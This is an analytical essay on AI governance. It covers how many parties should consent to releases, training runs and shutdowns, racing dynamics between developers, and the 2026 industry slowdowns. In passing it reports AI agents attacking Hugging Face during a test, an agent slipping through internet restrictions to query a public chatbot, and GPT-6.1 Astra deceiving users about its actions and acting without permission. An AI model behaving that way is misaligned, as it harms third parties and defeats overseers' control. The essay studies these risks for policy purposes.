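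Cosmos Institute recounts that Ostrom, facing a similar problem with climate change, argued that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel because waiting for a global treaty would increase the risk for everyone. Her argument is strong for emissions because they accumulate, so each cut helps a little even if other places do nothing, but it is weaker for an AI accident that a single careless developer could cause. Chatham House suspects that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, which is dangerous if that crisis might be irreversible.

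The best division of labour may depend on whether people can undo the harm. Hospitals, insurers and professional bodies can experiment with rules for using AI in medicine and correct their mistakes. Cosmos Institute accepts that states need to coordinate thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Polycentric Governance of Sentient Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, goes further by proposing that independent experts, paid by the state, have final approval over the commercial release of AGI. The paper does not test this proposal, and much of its argument rests on the contested assumption that AGI will probably be sentient.

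A check on commercial release would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the main model was an internal prototype and the harm occurred during testing. To prevent a similar accident, an overseer would need access to the developer's tests while they were running and the authority to stop them. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had that authority and let the test continue.

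## How many must agree before anyone may act

Dividing authority among several people can make it easier or harder to act, depending on how many must agree. Suppose five people at OpenAI had shared the authority to stop its June 2026 test. If any one of them could have stopped it alone, the agents would have kept running only if all five missed the danger. If all five had to agree, one person who doubted the danger could have kept the test going.

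Rules that let one party act alone and rules that require several to agree are both common in AI governance. A developer can release its own model without asking other developers, so a release needs only one willing developer. A federal AI law needs the House, the Senate and usually the president, so one refusal can be enough to prevent it. The better rule for a given decision depends on which mistakes people make, how much harm those mistakes do and how long agreement takes.

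### Approving the bad and rejecting the good

Anyone who judges proposals will sometimes approve a bad one and sometimes reject a good one. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) examined how an organisation's structure affects these two errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In what they call a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and it goes ahead if either accepts it. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher one, and both must accept a project for it to go ahead.

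If each firm or bureau accepts a given project with probability *p*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² and the hierarchy with probability *p*². The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive unless *p* is 0 or 1. A project that each accepts half the time has a 75 per cent chance of acceptance in the polyarchy and 25 per cent in the hierarchy. The polyarchy therefore accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones, however one defines good and bad.

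The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose five independent judges each approve a harmful act with probability 0.1 and a beneficial one with probability 0.8. The formulas give the chance that each kind of act goes ahead.

| Approvals required | Formula | Harmful act | Beneficial act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ | 41% | 99.97% |
| At least three | 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ | 0.86% | 94.2% |
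| All five | *p*⁵ | 0.001% | 32.8% |

The majority rule does well on both errors, and either extreme is better only when the stakes are very unequal. Suppose harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common. Letting any one judge approve beats a majority only if the benefit of a typical beneficial act is at least about seven times the damage of a harmful one. Requiring all five to approve beats a majority only if the damage is at least about 72 times the benefit. A new chatbot feature will seldom meet that condition, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic might. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best level of consensus for a committee when evaluating projects also costs money.

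These figures change if the judges tend to think alike. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same safety report and vote identically, and the other half they judge independently. Each still approves a harmful act 10 per cent of the time. If all five must approve, the chance that a harmful act goes ahead rises from 0.001 per cent to 5 per cent. If one approval is enough, it falls from 41 per cent to about 25 per cent, because there are fewer separate chances for a mistaken approval. The chance that a beneficial act gets all five approvals rises from 33 per cent to 56 per cent.

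The ratios of seven and 72 do not change, because every rule gives the same result when the judges vote identically. But the choice of rule matters only half as much. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of courtroom juries and many expert panels share their evidence in this way. Giving judges separate access to an AI model may therefore help more than adding judges.

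### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group and is likely to have overestimated the value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, which resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

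If the action's true value is *V* and *F*(*x*) is the chance that a person's error is below *x*, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is:

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

When *V* is negative, this is the chance of a harmful mistake. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, one person acts about 16 per cent of the time, but in a group of four the chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent. If *V* is −2, the chance is 11 per cent with five people and 90 per cent with a hundred. So a large group may take an obviously terrible action that a small group would usually avoid.

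Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm", but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If an action has a true value of +1 and four people must all consent, at least one will block it about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse too, and cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Giving every member a veto therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the group then acts too rarely instead of too often.

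People can reduce the curse by sharing their evidence before they decide. If they can't, each can demand a larger margin before acting. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. The group can also let one person decide for everyone. Even picking that person arbitrarily, such as by height, removes the group's bias towards acting, although the person may still be wrong. A majority vote does better because one extreme estimate cannot settle the result. American microbiologists showed that a group can hold back in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

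A vote among AI developers would leave out many of the most cautious people. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people could have acquired the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the action was wrong. Somebody who considers frontier AI too dangerous to build, for example, will probably not own a frontier developer. The vote would also leave out nearly everyone whom a mistake could harm.

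One objection to this restraint is that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, since most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a general rule of conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that another reason to conform would slow progress, because punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back.

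This is convincing for most science and for whistleblowing, but less so for releasing dangerous AI. Ellsberg's colleagues had careers to protect and perhaps mistakes to hide, so their silence is weak evidence of what served the public interest. A developer who wants to release a model is instead under pressure to act, because it may lose customers by waiting. One of the post's heroes is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to treat a warning of American missiles as real in 1983. His example supports letting one person stop a disaster, which is different from letting one person start something that nobody can undo.

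### Too many users or too many owners

So far, the people involved have made honest mistakes. Buchanan and Yoon's *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000) shows that the two rules also fail in opposite ways when everybody judges correctly but pursues their own profit. They imagine a car park beside a village. Each additional car makes parking there less valuable, until drivers would do just as well to park a mile away.

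Let *Q* be the amount of parking people use, where 1 is the amount at which the car park loses all its advantage, and let *P* be what a space is worth. In the model, *P* = 1 − *Q*. A sole owner earns *PQ*, which is highest when the car park is half full.

Now suppose two firms may each park as many cars as they like. If one takes a share *q* of the space, the other does best by taking half of what is left, or (1 − *q*)/2. Both are satisfied only when each takes a third, so together they use two-thirds. Neither firm considers the congestion it causes for the other.

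Suppose instead that one firm sells red permits, another sells green ones, and every driver needs both. Each seller sets its price without considering the sales the other loses as a result. If the red permit costs *r*, the green seller earns most by charging (1 − *r*)/2. Each ends up charging a third, so parking costs two-thirds and drivers use only a third of the capacity.

If *n* firms use the capacity independently, they take *n*/(*n* + 1) of it, but if each firm independently controls a veto, they allow only 1/(*n* + 1) of it to be used. Total profit is *n*/(*n* + 1)² in both cases.

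| Number of firms | Use if each may park freely | Use if each must give permission | Profit, as a share of the sole owner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 89% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 56% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 18% |

Buchanan and Yoon mention buildings in Moscow that stood empty in the 1990s because several agencies each had to approve a tenant, while traders worked from kiosks in the street. A company that wanted to train a medical model on patient records could have the same problem if five hospital groups each set their own fee. Each fee might be reasonable, but the total could still make the project unprofitable.

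The model's exact symmetry depends on a straight-line relationship between price and use. The model also assumes that the permit sellers cannot make a deal with each other, though both would gain by agreeing on a lower total price. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that regulators may not want money and may need a legal reason to refuse. A regulator who sincerely opposes a project might not accept any payment.

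For AI, the economic model's most important omission is harm to people outside the market. Parking too many cars annoys other drivers, but releasing a dangerous AI system can injure people who never use it. The most profitable amount of use for a sole owner could then be far too high. For harmless knowledge, it would be too low, because copying a file does not crowd anyone out. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) therefore calls the case for a single owner misleading when the resource is knowledge. The economic model explains why requiring more permits can waste a valuable resource, but a government can't use it to decide how much AI to allow.

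### What agreement costs

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had already considered how many people should have to agree in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* adds together two costs. The first is external costs, the harms a person expects to suffer from other people's decisions. If any taxpayer could order repairs to their own street at public expense, people would order too many, and everybody would pay for them. External costs fall as more people must agree to a decision, and they reach zero when everyone must agree.

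The cost of reaching agreement rises with the number of supporters required, and rises fastest near unanimity. If a project needs three supporters out of five, its backers can replace one who makes unreasonable demands, but if it needs all five, each can demand most of the gain in return for its consent. Buchanan and Tullock count the good agreements that people never reach as part of this cost.

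The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. In the invented example below, the expected external cost of a moderately harmful kind of decision falls from 60 to 35, 18, 7 and 0 as the number of required consents rises from one to five. These figures are a tenth as large for minor harm and ten times as large for severe harm.

| Consents required | Cost of agreeing | Total, minor harm | Total, moderate harm | Total, severe harm |
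|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | **8** | 62 | 602 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.5 | 40 | 355 |
| 3 | 10 | 11.8 | 28 | 190 |
| 4 | 20 | 20.7 | **27** | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

The best number of consents rises from one to five as the possible harm grows. This matches Buchanan and Tullock's view that people will accept a decision process that takes more time and effort when the decision could badly harm them. For example, they say a zoning board may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before it changes how an owner may use land. Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity.

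But unanimity protects only the people who have a vote. If five developers all consented to a risky release, the external cost to them might be zero, but it could be enormous for everyone else. Requiring consent from more developers does little to protect those people. Giving a representative of the public a vote might do more.

Rules that require many parties to agree also preserve whatever rules already exist. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. He argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players increases, as their views diverge, and as each becomes more united internally. He uses the term "policy stability" for the difficulty of making significant changes.

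Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10. The president wants 3, the House wants 8, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. If the current law is at 4, the president will accept only a weaker law and the House only a stricter one, so nothing changes. Adding a Senate that wants 5 makes no difference, because the other two are already deadlocked. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls the Senate in this case "absorbed", since its position lies between the others'. But if the current law is at 0, all three prefer any law between 0 and 6. Several veto players can therefore agree on a reform if they all want to move the current law in the same direction.

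Tsebelis gives a European example of a change in the rule itself. National governments had in practice needed unanimity to pass European laws. In 1987 the Single European Act made a large majority enough, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market. The new rule surely helped, but the governments had adopted it because they already wanted the single market, so it may not fully explain their progress.

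In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis argues that stability is good if the existing policy is good, but bad if the policy is harmful or a sudden shock has made it unsuitable. He also expects judges and officials to act more independently when legislators cannot change the law. The attempt to override state AI laws by executive order, after the Senate had refused to override them, somewhat resembles this.

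Developers need no federal licence, so a deadlock in Congress leaves each of them free to act alone. Letting many people block legislation can therefore leave no one able to block AI development. The speed of AI progress makes this worse. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a system of enormous power in the years Congress may take to pass a law.

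### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights has the two features that make acting alone most dangerous: one developer can do it, and nobody can reverse it. Suppose ten developers have models that could help someone design a pathogen, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. If one does, the others' refusal to publish gives no protection, since anyone can download the published model and remove its safeguards.

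Open release also has large benefits. In July 2026, 25 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter calling for wider use of models with published weights. According to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Researchers can examine open-weight models for faults, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Organisations in poorer countries can adapt them to their own languages. A company that keeps its weights private can hide flaws, raise prices or withdraw the service.

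Publishing weights also divides power, because it reduces the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues feared. If existing developers could veto publication, they could block free competitors to the services they sell. Truthout doubts that publication spreads power very far, because running models at scale still requires chips and cloud services from a few companies, several of which signed the letter. But even partial independence helps a university that would otherwise depend entirely on one supplier.

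These benefits justify letting developers publish most models without anyone else's consent. If a model adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download, blocking it loses the benefits and prevents little harm. Requiring consent from several parties is most justified for the first publication of a capability that could kill many people. Even then, the developer could first offer the model as an online service. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. His company sells online services, so he has a commercial reason to favour them, but they are also the only kind of release that can really be reversed.

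A strict rule also blocks fewer beneficial models when a refusal need not be final. Under the five-judge rule that requires every approval, a beneficial model has only a 33 per cent chance of passing each time. If the developer could apply five times and the judges assessed the model afresh each time, that chance would rise to 86 per cent, while a harmful model's chance would be only about 0.005 per cent. In practice the judges would probably repeat some of their earlier mistakes, so the developer should have to bring new evidence. Repeated attempts are far more dangerous if one approval is enough, because a harmful model would then have a 93 per cent chance of passing in five attempts.

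### Starting a training run

A training run is easier to undo than publication. The developer can stop it and delete the weights, though it loses the money already spent and an agent may do damage in the meantime. The judges also know less at this stage because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested.

Suppose five judges review each project before a training run, and each independently approves a harmful project with probability 0.4 and a beneficial one with probability 0.6. If a majority must agree, they would approve 32 per cent of the harmful projects and 68 per cent of the beneficial ones. If all five must agree, they would approve only 1 per cent of the harmful projects, but they would also block 92 per cent of the beneficial ones. Requiring more approvals doesn't give the judges the evidence they lack. It mostly stops all projects, which amounts to a ban on large training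 runs. Someone who thinks the next generation of models is too dangerous to build may want that, but should argue for a ban openly.

For other training runs, it makes more sense to require few consents at the start and more as the model becomes more capable. A developer could pause at agreed points to let inspectors test the unfinished model, and continue only if a majority approved. The inspectors would then judge the model itself instead of a plan. Pausing would delay the developer, and rivals who did not pause might get ahead.

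If five agencies each demanded a quarter of a project's expected profit, or concessions worth as much, in return for consent, their demands would exceed the whole profit. A law could prevent this by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and setting a deadline for each decision. Much would then depend on whether a missed deadline counted as consent or refusal. Under OpenAI's proposed federal law, an understaffed agency that missed its testing deadline would in effect consent.

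### Switching a system off

In an emergency, officials must decide whether to approve a shutdown, and refusing may be the most dangerous choice. The figures in the five-judge table apply here too. Suppose each of five officials recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8 and mistakes a false alarm for one with probability 0.1. They will stop the system in 99.97 per cent of real emergencies if any one of them can switch it off, but in only 32.8 per cent if all five must agree.

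A one-person rule would also shut the system down in 41 per cent of false alarms. Requiring two officials to agree seems a good compromise, since it would stop the system in 99.3 per cent of real emergencies and only 8 per cent of false alarms. These figures assume that every official can be reached in time. If each has only a 50 per cent chance of being reachable, the two-person rule works in 66 per cent of real emergencies, compared with 92 per cent for a one-person rule and 1 per cent for a five-person rule.

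One person should therefore be able to stop most AI systems, at least for a short time. Restarting a system could require a majority of the officials to agree after seeing the evidence, because the danger may still be there and a few hours' delay usually does little harm. To discourage abuse, the shutdown could lapse after a day unless a majority confirmed it, much like the 14-day limit on suspending a developer.

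Some AI systems are dangerous to switch off. If one official could shut down the AI running a power grid or a country's air defences, an enemy would need to bribe or deceive only that person to disable it. Such a system needs a safe fallback, such as human operators who can take over, before one person gets the power to stop it. Without a fallback, it may be safer to require agreement from two officials who are always on duty, so that a single traitor can't shut the system down and a necessary shutdown isn't delayed by a long search for signatures.

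Publishing a model's weights makes a shutdown much harder, whatever the law says about consent, because everyone with a copy must stop. If 100 organisations hold copies and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying an order to stop, the chance that all of them obey is about 37 per cent.

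## Racing among independent developers

Postponing a risky training run sets a developer back whether or not its competitors also wait. Developers A and B faced this problem in the earlier example, but they could only test fully or release immediately. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each developer choose how much safety to give up, and worked out how that choice changes with the number of competitors and what they know about each other.

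### How much safety to give up

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

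A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *se* more than losing to it, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

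*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams keep complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

When two teams race with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 and both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, it would win 59.5 per cent of the time and expect about 0.54. Its rival then has a reason to cut too, and they settle only when both reach 0.5. Neither team gains by moving from there, since cutting to 0.4 would bring 0.238 and returning to 0.6 would bring 0.243. Each team now expects 0.25, half of what it would expect if both had kept complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

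Less enmity makes the race safer. If *e* were 0.5, the two teams would take full precautions. A larger μ also helps, because when teams differ widely in capability, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

### What the teams know

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not anyone else's, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take fewer precautions.

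If every team knows every capability, the leader always wins, with a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the two strongest teams. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 0.5, its safety level is 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the runner-up doesn't try to overtake. It would if the leader were any more careful.

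The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two settings and gives the probability of disaster.

| Setting | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

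In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether teams that do know should share that information depends on the enmity between them. In the table's two-team cases, sharing increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is lower.

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest team is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are two.

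These results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, the race happens once and the winner takes everything, which exaggerates the pressure on companies that release new AI systems every few months and can recover from a bad one. Only the winner can cause a disaster, which understates the risk, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The teams also know exactly how much risk each safety cut adds, and they suffer from a disaster themselves. A company that underestimated the risk, or cared little about outsiders, would cut safety more.

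The finding about ignorance concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues did not model teams that can observe each other's safety levels. Such teams might agree to be careful as long as the others were, so the finding is not an argument against safety inspections of laboratories.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that precautions only slow a team down. If careful developers attracted better staff and more customers, those gains would partly offset the delay.

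### A race to the top

Dario Amodei built Anthropic's strategy on the possibility that competition can lead companies to adopt safer practices. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its reputation for responsible practices attracts staff, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

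The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be changed slightly so that better recruitment and sales make up for half the speed lost to precautions. In the worked case, two teams would then keep complete safety, while five would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. A race to the top could therefore be strong enough to stop a race between two developers but too weak to stop one among five.

Rivals can also expose each other's faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as a main reason for slowing down, though he added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. Companies may keep such criticism mild because harsh criticism invites the same in return.

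According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is plausible for a chatbot that lies to its users, but much less so for badly isolated tests inside a laboratory, which customers never see and which may harm other people.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic leads its rivals towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as well as towards better practices. He draws this from Amodei's admission that a leading company has more power to raise others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the improvement isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second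 place.

Mowshowitz also objects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to show that they fit in, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter. He also asks how Amodei knows that Anthropic can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find that out.

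Amodei's recruitment story is credible, but he is describing his own company's success and gives no figures. Mowshowitz is right that it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's example outweighs the acceleration. Developers' behaviour during 2026 is a better test, because several publicly slowed down and their competitors had to decide how to respond.

### Who slowed down in 2026, and who followed

| Event in 2026 | What prompted it | What competitors did |
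|---|---|---|
| July: the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Employees' concern | Several chief executives supported pacing in September |
| August: OpenAI pauses some training | The Hugging Face attack and an alarming forecast about its next model | Meta sped up |
| September: Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | Its own decision | OpenAI made the same promise |
| September: OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Another escape by an agent | Google and Anthropic released new models in the next two months |
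| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests | The same |
| November: Anthropic delays a training run and adds a 14-day wait | Its own decision | OpenAI proposed shared limits but announced no matching delay |

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the letter as calling for preparations in case developers needed to slow down. By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026), but the petition did not bind their employers.

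OpenAI slowed down unilaterally in August, but its own failures had made the slowdown hard to avoid. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cited early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety policy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

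In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that developers in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

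Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither response endorsed the full plan. The promise about evaluators is the clearest case of one developer matching another. But Infobae reports that Altman had already told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow down and that he wanted competitors to do the same, so Anthropic's example may have affected the timing more than the direction. The promise also required little delay. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has since given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

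OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. The company later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it had not known whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. As of 1 December, it was unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

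The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved in late September. In tests, it deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor had, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Altman called shelving it part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the decision is evidence that customers can make caution profitable, at least for faults they would notice. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and by November its newest models included GPT-6.2 Astra.

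In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to reciprocate by releasing no new top model until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Restraint on releases did not spread across the industry that autumn.

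Anthropic slowed down again at the end of November, this time without an incident. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to at least January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

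Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or see the new run begin. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. This makes the delay less of a new sacrifice, but it is probably real, because a company risks legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus.

### How a waiting period works

The most specific of Amodei's November proposals concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. METR had reported that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones, though it exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

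Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can help build its successor in 100 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 114 days, and a 75-day wait would lengthen it to 175. If better AI later cut building time to ten days, the 14-day wait would still allow about 15 generations a year, while the 75-day wait would allow about four. The longer wait therefore matters most if AI research speeds up dramatically, which is when people would most need time to study each model. The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

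Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's view that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the invented example, a company that waited 75 days each generation while its competitors did not would lose about five months over two generations. That may be why Anthropic chose a much shorter wait for itself than it wants for everyone. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. An evaluator inside the company could check this, but only if they could see what researchers ask the model to do.

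OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they name no one to verify compliance and specify no consequences for a company that breaks the agreement. Amodei would put the limits in a law instead.

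OpenAI also promised to publish its own perplexity figures. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because a laggard learns how far behind it is and a leader learns how few precautions it can take without losing its lead. But developers can't enforce a threshold without measuring capability. One solution would be to give the figures only to an inspector, who would tell competitors whether each company had stayed within the limit. OpenAI's figures aren't yet good enough for this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and outsiders can't verify the company's numbers.

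### An agreement or a cartel

A binding agreement to slow down would relieve developers of the pressure to race, but American law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep the other from taking its customers. If both agreed to spend half as much, each would save $5 billion without losing ground to the other, while customers would wait longer for better models. The companies would gain even if the agreement made nobody safer, so their willingness to sign doesn't prove that safety is their motive.

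*AI Pacing Agreements*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the legality of such an agreement depends largely on how a court classifies it. A court will condemn a bare restriction on output without weighing any justification, but if the restriction supports a legitimate joint project, the court will weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies therefore take a greater legal risk by agreeing to slow down together than by jointly funding safety research while each sets its own timetable. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which the firm cites, the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

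In November 2025, before any of the pauses, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of antitrust law might deter even useful cooperation such as joint testing. In September 2026, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

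Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel.

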